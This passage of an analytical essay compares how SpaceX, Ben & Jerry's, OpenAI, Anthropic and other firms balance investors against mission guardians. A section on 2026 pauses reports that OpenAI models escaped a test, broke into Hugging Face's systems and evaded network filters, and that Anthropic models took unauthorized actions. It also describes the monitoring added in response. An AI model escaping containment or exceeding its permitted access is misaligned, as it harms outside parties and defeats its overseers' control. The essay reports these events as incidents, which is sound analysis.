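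| Bring a class action | Yes | Yes | No, if courts uphold the ban |

Everybody except Musk has about 18 percent of the votes, so nobody can solicit holders of 67 percent without asking him for his.

SpaceX restricts where and how its shareholders may sue. For decades, the SEC in practice kept companies from listing if they required shareholders to use arbitration, in which a private tribunal replaces the court, but it dropped that policy in September 2025. Delaware banned such clauses for disputes about a company's internal affairs, but Texas did not. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) describes how SpaceX took advantage of the change. Nearly all shareholder disputes must go first to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. If a court makes a final ruling that a dispute doesn't belong there, the dispute goes to arbitration. Wherever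 it is heard, shareholders give up jury trials and may not sue as a class.

Congress gave federal courts exclusive power over claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against misleading investors. SpaceX argues that shareholders can waive this and that the Texas court can hear such claims. The law professor Mohsen Manesh doubts that SpaceX's lawyers expect to win that argument. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), he argues that they designed the rules to send these claims to arbitration, where federal law protects a ban on class actions most strongly. An investor can't go to arbitration until she has a final judgment that nobody can appeal, so she could spend years in court before anyone considers whether SpaceX misled her.

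The ban is more vulnerable in the Texas court, which still hears claims about the listing documents and claims under state law. It also has a drawback for SpaceX, because a class settlement ends a dispute with everyone at once, but a victory over one investor in arbitration doesn't bind the next. In July, lawyers said in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026) that somebody would certainly challenge the rules, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate cases. No court appears to have ruled on the rules by early December.

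### Did shareholders agree to this?

SpaceX's defenders can point out that the company described these rules in detail in its prospectus and still raised $75 billion. If the rules make the shares less valuable, buyers should have paid less for them, just as Jensen and Meckling argued that investors pay less when they expect waste from a founder. Musk and the earlier shareholders would then have borne the cost.

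Many shareholder suits have also achieved little. In the early 2010s, shareholders sued over more than 90% of large American mergers. Most settlements gave shareholders a few extra disclosures and their lawyers a fee. When investors sue because a company misled the market, the company usually pays, so its current shareholders compensate other investors and the lawyers take a share. An investor who owns many companies may pay in some cases and receive money in others, and gain little overall.

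Truth on the Market accepts that shareholder protection matters but calls it an incomplete way to judge SpaceX. Texas offers companies fixed rules they can plan around. The Texas Lawbook explains that Delaware's judges have traditionally reserved the right to stop conduct that is legal but unfair.

The argument that shareholders consented is strongest for people who bought shares in the listing and much weaker for Tesla's shareholders. They approved the move to Texas in June 2024, eleven months before Texas allowed the 3 percent threshold. Tesla's board adopted the threshold in May 2025 without a shareholder vote.

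The complaint about waste also applies less to some kinds of suit than others. In a derivative suit over self-dealing, the founder, the directors or their insurers pay the company, so shareholders aren't just paying one another. A minimum shareholding for suing would be reasonable if it only kept out people with trivial stakes. Delaware's rule for listed public benefit corporations, under which $2 million of shares is enough to sue, would have kept out Tornetta without requiring a $53 billion stake.

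Losing the right to bring class actions hurts small investors most. If a false statement costs a million people $500 each, their losses total $500 million, but none of them will spend millions on a lawsuit to recover $500. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* argues that even large investors would find separate cases too expensive. Deminor profits from funding investors' lawsuits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem for small investors is hard to dispute.

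The critics have the better case on the 3 percent threshold, because it blocks strong claims as well as weak ones. The broader disagreement depends on whether founders strike worse deals for their companies when they have less reason to fear a lawsuit. Comparing companies that adopted the Texas threshold with companies that didn't could mislead, because founders who plan to do business with their own companies have the most reason to adopt it. Senate Bill 21 allows a better comparison, since it applied to every controlled company in Delaware at once. Researchers could check whether those companies stopped asking minority shareholders to approve deals with controllers and began paying controllers higher prices, while similar companies in other states did not.

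A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would need approval from holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. Both companies formed special committees in October to consider closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. They had not settled terms by Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

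Tesla's shareholders would therefore have a real vote. Musk owns a little under a fifth of Tesla, counting the options the Delaware court restored. If his own shares count, he would need the votes of about two-fifths of the rest, and anyone who didn't vote would in effect be voting no. His financial motive would be stronger than in the xAI deal, because he owns about 40 percent of SpaceX, excluding shares he hasn't earned. He would gain roughly 20 cents for every dollar the terms shifted from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's.

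## What happened when guardians overrode investors

Musk's shareholders at least know that he gains when their shares rise. Unilever, when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and the investors in OpenAI put money into companies where some of the people in charge had no such financial interest. These guardians made decisions that the investors strongly opposed, at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023. Both times the investors got the decision reversed, and most of the guardians eventually lost their positions.

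### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after the company sold stock to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company the next year. To get the deal, it agreed to leave the company with a partly independent board, according to Fried and Reiter, who give a detailed account of what followed. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

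The Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the independent directors filled the other nine themselves. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board controlled charitable giving and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the company's name if a majority reasonably judged the license inconsistent with the brand. But a license is also an ordinary business decision, so the board's powers overlapped with Unilever's.

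Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private for twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever kept the plant open. The directors protected people outside the company at some cost to its owner, which is roughly what supporters of guardians hope for.

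### The dispute over Israel

Since the late 1980s Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license in Israel and in territories it has occupied since 1967. Around 2014 activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in those territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took up the cause, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan for an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger couldn't stop selling in the settlements without ending sales in Israel too.

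On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC that it did not reflect their position.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued both companies. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined the company's board in July 2022.

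By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave him what he needed to run the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had set out to end his license, but he now owned the business and no longer needed their consent.

The directors sued Unilever, which settled that December. The company promised $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from a Palestinian cooperative or on direct help for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected the groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in 2024.

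In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years on the Ben & Jerry's board, counting the years they had already served. This removed Mittal and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only the two company appointees remained on a board meant to have eleven members. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

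### What the guardians cost and gained

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they thought their mission required. The evidence for a large loss to investors is weaker than it looks. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021, in a week when it also reported disappointing results and warned about rising costs. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company's value. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but he had other problems, including a failed bid for a consumer health business.

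The directors did less damage to their own cause than the phrase suggests, too. Zinger had held the license for more than thirty years and would probably have kept selling if they had done nothing. They lost the power to stop him later, but won a promise worth at least $20 million to Palestinian farmers. (They later accused Unilever of not keeping it.)

It is also unclear whether the boycott was part of their mission. Fried and Reiter argue that it wasn't, because the company had historically prioritized causes such as sustainability and charity, and its charter describes the mission as nonpartisan. But the same sentence in the charter includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the directors could reasonably have thought that this covered the settlements. Unilever had agreed to a mission so broad that nobody in 2000 could have predicted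 which causes later directors would think it covered.

### How OpenAI came to have investors

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". At first it had guardians but no investors. Donations funded it, and its directors, who acted as the guardians, chose their own successors. Musk left the board in 2018.

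OpenAI's leaders soon decided that donations would never pay for the research they wanted to do. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion and later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion.

The new company had a "capped profit" structure. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, up to 100 times, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment is $1.3 trillion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

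OpenAI warned every investor that they might lose their entire investment and that it would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". Its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's directors apparently owed investors nothing.

### Five days in November 2023

At noon on November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a RAND scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They had left Brockman, the board's chair, out of the call, and he resigned the same day. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. (One example emerged later: the directors had not known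 that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT until after it had done so.)

Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the for-profit company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It expressed confidence in OpenAI that day but privately pressed the board to take Altman back, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

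On November 19 the directors replaced Mira Murati, the interim chief executive they had appointed two days earlier, with Emmett Shear. Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

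The board gave way on November 22. Altman became chief executive again, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

### Why the staff's threat worked

Many employees had been expecting to sell shares. After the dismissal in November, investors began to pull out of such sales and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. After Altman returned, Thrive completed a purchase of employees' shares in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the old price could now sell them for about $2.8 million.

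Normally, employees with valuable unsold shares can't credibly threaten to leave all at once, because their departure would destroy the shares' value. Altman's dismissal weakened that restraint, because the shares already looked close to worthless without him and Microsoft had assured everyone of a job. Employees who signed the letter risked very little and might restore the value of their shares.

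Money isn't the only explanation, though. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of incompetence, and many probably believed this or liked Altman. Others may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of motives is partly speculation.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers. Altman had said that June that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off, its work would be "effectively paralyzed". OpenAI had also received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was expected to come as cloud computing credits. The directors knew, without being told, that Microsoft could withhold money and computing power while hiring OpenAI's staff.

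### Guardians who do too little

A few weeks later, Roberto Tallarita, who had joined Bebchuk in criticizing stakeholder governance, wrote that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Hart and Zingales had argued that market pressure wears down a company's social commitments, which they called amoral drift. Tallarita was the first to apply this idea to AI developers.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops his argument. OpenAI had protected its directors from ordinary shareholders, who had little power over it anyway. But it had given large claims on future profits to its employees and Microsoft, either of which could cripple it by withdrawing labor or computers. These superstakeholders wanted profit as much as any investor and had much more leverage.

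A young company needs scarce engineers and expensive computing, but it doesn't have enough cash to pay for them and banks are reluctant to lend to it. It therefore can't easily avoid paying in shares, which give the recipients a stake in its profits. In most companies, employees have a reason to resist the pursuit of profit, because it may lower their wages or eliminate their jobs. Skilled AI developers have little to fear, since another company will hire them immediately. The article concludes that guardians at AI companies will tend to give in to pressure for profit.

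### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they also worry that guardians may do too much. Because investors can't dismiss them and they have no pay package to guide them, guardians may pursue a personal cause or overestimate their own power. Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that guardians will hurt investors and defeat their own mission in the process.

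Fried and Reiter think this happened at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they thought he was moving too fast and hiding things from them. He came back, and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded people, later left and founded competitors. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

These two diagnoses explain different parts of the crisis. Fried and Reiter better explain Altman's dismissal, because a board already tamed by profit-seeking employees and suppliers would never have dismissed him. But fear of what superstakeholders could do explains why he returned within five days. Directors may overreach if they don't understand how much the company depends on its staff and suppliers, and seeing what happened may make their successors too cautious.

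At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians fought Unilever for years and showed little sign of moving toward profit. Unilever still defeated them, because it controlled operations and could sign a settlement with Zinger, which the directors had to ask a court to undo. The case shows that an owner can defeat guardians without the support of employees who want to sell their shares. It doesn't refute the theory of superstakeholders, because Unilever owned all the shares and the company had no such employees.

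Fried and Reiter are less convincing on whether OpenAI's guardians made things worse. Altman would also have stayed in charge if the guardians had left him alone. The guardians lost their seats, but Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Investors came close to losing everything, but by February 2024 OpenAI's value had nearly tripled in a year.

Their sample also has only two companies, and both became famous because something went badly wrong. Guardians who quietly stop a harmful decision, as the directors did when they saved the Waterbury plant, attract much less attention.

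### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Perhaps the 2023 board failed because it handled Altman's dismissal badly, not because guardians are bound to lose. The directors surprised their largest investor, gave the public no examples of what Altman had done, and chose an interim chief executive who joined the revolt against them within three days. One of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman also changed sides.

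OpenAI's new board published the conclusions of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2024. The firm found that the old directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilize the company, and that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the November 2023 dispute was less of a contest between safety and profit than either academic account suggests. But WilmerHale reported to directors who owed their seats to the old board's defeat, and OpenAI published only a summary.

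Toner has since said that the board kept its plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. The directors could still have waited until employees had sold their shares, found a successor who would support them, and published their evidence after firing Altman. Those steps would have weakened the revolt considerably, but the board would still have had no other source of computing power, and Microsoft could still have offered jobs. Poor preparation explains why the board lost so quickly, but a better-prepared board might also have lost.

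In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience that AI companies should not govern themselves. They had held about as much formal power as guardians can have, and they wanted governments to regulate the industry.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI's managers proposed turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a large stake but have no control. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing the profit cap. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had to approve the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on October 28.

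| | From 2015 | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit | For-profit company under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
| What investors can earn | No investors | Up to a fixed multiple | No limit |
| What the nonprofit can earn | No shares | Everything above the investors' limits | The return on 26% of the shares, plus more shares if OpenAI reaches a target value |
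| What directors owe investors | No investors | Apparently nothing | A balance between profit, the mission and other people's interests, except on safety and security |

Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company. Other investors and current and former employees had the remaining 47 percent.

Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but its 26 percent stake would be worth $208 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, compared with the $4 trillion the nonprofit would have received under the old terms. The nonprofit would get the same amount either way if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion. These figures leave out the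 extra shares the nonprofit may receive and any new shares OpenAI sells to others. So the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it gave up most of its claim on the extraordinary success that the cap was meant for.

### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. Accounts have differed on who can remove them. Fried and Reiter found that the company's charter gives this power to the Foundation, and also lets holders of two-thirds of the other shares remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

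The power of shareholders other than the Foundation to remove a director is weak, because it takes two-thirds of their votes. They held 74 percent of the company after the restructuring, so they needed about 49 percent to agree. Without Microsoft they had only 47 percent, so if all shares carried equal votes, they could not remove a director without its help. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation could immediately appoint a replacement of its choosing.

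The Foundation can also veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's stated public benefit. The attorneys general insisted that most of the company's directors be independent of management and that the Foundation keep its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. They treat everything the committee decides as a safety and security question, on which the company's directors must ignore profit. A director therefore can't object that one of its decisions is too expensive.

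But the guardians mostly supervise themselves. After the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee, and the attorneys general required its chair to stay off the company's board. The committee's other members could approve a release as company directors and then review it as guardians. The overlap spares the Foundation a fight with a separate board that might side with investors, but it also means that no separate board reviews the directors' decisions.

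If the Foundation appoints or keeps directors who act against the mission, the attorneys general can apparently intervene. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials will always have the means or political strength to do so. Tallarita has noted that attorney general offices are usually too busy and understaffed to supervise nonprofits closely.

Fried and Reiter do not expect another revolt by OpenAI's guardians soon. OpenAI presumably chose the current directors partly because they would behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation's directors also decide how to give away its money. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation $13 billion. This stake gives the guardians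 some of the superstakeholders' reasons to favor profit.

Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over several decades, though, as successors who are not yet known replace the current directors. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's also avoided open conflict with the company's owner for twenty years.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024 to hold it to its original mission. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit, which he had helped found and fund, by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. He also owned xAI, a competing AI developer that would have benefited from any restriction on OpenAI.

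Musk lost his federal case against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company in 2019, more than five years before he filed. The result therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to him or misused charitable assets. Musk has appealed, and if he wins on the time limit, a court may still have to decide those questions.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, and Delaware doesn't let donors sue. If the attorneys general are satisfied with OpenAI's conduct, someone who thinks it has abandoned its mission will struggle to get a judge to hear the complaint.

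### A later stock market listing

OpenAI has delayed its IPO, and reports differ on why. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing that year, and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) attributed the decision to safety. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman told Fortune the company would not rush. Both reasons may be genuine, since OpenAI paused some of its training that August and September.

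OpenAI has meanwhile continued to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In early November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it had raised the first $11 billion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and by December 1 it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

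If OpenAI listed its shares, shareholders would need a much smaller stake to sue over how its directors balance profit against the mission. The minimum would fall from 2 percent of the company, worth $25 billion at the latest valuation, to shares worth $2 million.

Once any initial restrictions end, employees could also sell their shares on the market instead of relying on sales the company arranges. If the guardians then halted a valuable product, employees who had already sold would have less to lose, while the others would see within minutes how far the value of their shares had fallen.

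## Whether the form of control changes how AI developers act

If mission guardians make a difference, companies that have them should sometimes give up money or time that other companies would keep. Five large developers allow a rough comparison. Founders control Alphabet, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mission guardians. All five have made promises about safety, so the comparison depends on what they do when keeping a promise means giving something up.

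### Three chatbots in 2022

In 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an AI model that could hold a convincing conversation. Google kept its model from the general public, and its executives told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude that summer and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Google announced a rival in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March.

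These events give little support to the case for guardians. OpenAI was the only one of the three companies whose guardians had the final say, and they learned about ChatGPT's release after it happened. Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots without having guardians (Anthropic set up its trust in 2023), though Google's motive was at least partly commercial. Both released their chatbots within a few months of ChatGPT.

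### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. It paused some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

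Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and had put its largest training run on hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring the escaped model because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

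The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing such training needs, so it now takes up about a sixth of the total. Over a year, that is about four times as much computing as a two-week pause leaves idle. The monitoring is probably the larger sacrifice, though the pause made the headlines.

On September 20 an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered this less serious than the July breach but abandoned the training run. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted until October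 1.

ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so OpenAI lost time and computing power but did not have to withdraw an existing product. A company without guardians might also have paused, since another breakout could have brought lawsuits and new laws. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate when OpenAI announced the first pause.

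### Anthropic's pause and its six-week delay

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its own models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. It announced the pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

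Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as damage control. On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the files that contain the model. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff away from teams that make its models more capable.

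Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The company had already collected the money from its offering. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check that, but the transfer of staff is a real sacrifice either way.

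The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it as AI took over more of the research, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model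 and found that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likened the new offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

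These estimates measure how much the delay slows AI down, which wasn't quite Anthropic's aim. Six weeks could be enough to fix a security weakness before the company trains a model worth stealing, even if the model arrives almost on schedule.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report more than a month later. These reports cost very little to write compared with training a model, so the delays suggest that neither company was willing to postpone a launch to finish one.

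In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. The same month, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. It did this shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety.

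Meta and xAI both gave up some use of their products, but under heavy outside pressure and on a smaller scale than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more about how they train models, and a pause at Meta or xAI might never become public.

### Promises that bend when they bind

A voluntary safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and says what the developer will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the other four companies followed. The table gives the main changes since the start of 2025.

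| Company | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Dropped a separate pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | Looser | Global competition, which it wants democracies to win |
| Google, September 2025 | Added manipulation and models that resist being shut down | Tighter | New research on these risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | First framework; promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a "critical" risk | Tighter | A promise to governments at a 2024 summit |
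| xAI, August 2025 | First final framework, about three months late | Tighter | The same promise |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones | Looser | What rivals might do |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | Compulsory monitoring; work on written safety arguments for training | Tighter | The July breach and Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards | Looser | Rivals would carry on regardless |
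| Anthropic, November 2026 | The 14-day wait | Tighter | A first step toward a limit on AI that improves AI |

Anthropic's change in February was the most surprising, because the company had built its reputation on that promise. Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying a model if the company led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Nine months later it delayed one, though no rule required it to.

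OpenAI announced it was rewriting its framework two weeks before it rated Astra "critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These changes mostly tightened the rules, but OpenAI could also have loosened them just as a model reached the top level. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

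OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened a central safety promise because of what their rivals were doing or might do. The two companies' guardians evidently either agreed with the changes or did not prevent them.

### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

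The two companies with guardians received the highest grades, but this is weak evidence that guardians improve conduct. One of the indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so a developer gets some credit just for having an unusual structure. The experts can also grade only what they can see, which favors companies that publish a lot. Meta did not answer the survey. The grades were published before Anthropic dropped its promise and the breakouts and pauses of 2026 occurred.

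Google is much closer to OpenAI on safety than to Meta or xAI. If founder control determined how safely a company behaves, Google should look more like the other two founder-controlled companies.

### If rivals take the business

Kaplan's reason for dropping the promise is the usual argument against a single company holding back. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of AI developers, described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. OpenAI made a similar complaint when it asked for shared rules, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

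The strength of this argument depends on where the danger comes from. The company in the earlier example could earn $20 billion by releasing a model six months early, at a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster costing $50 trillion. Suppose two companies have such a model. If both release early, the expected harm is $100 billion, but one of them decides to wait.

If the danger is that customers will misuse the model, and all of the careful company's customers move to its rival, the expected harm is still $100 billion and the careful company has given up $20 billion without reducing it. But if the danger is that a model will break out during testing, the careful company removes its own $50 billion of expected harm whatever its rival does. OpenAI's pauses were mostly about the second danger, so they were worthwhile even if nobody else paused.

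A careful company might still worry that a reckless one will overtake it and build the more dangerous models that come later. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with hypothetical odds. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer can believe that its own odds are the better ones.

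A rule that binds everybody avoids most of this problem. If both companies have to wait, customers can't switch to the other one, so each company mostly delays sales instead of losing them. This is why developers can sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to slow down much on their own.

### Can one company pull the others up?

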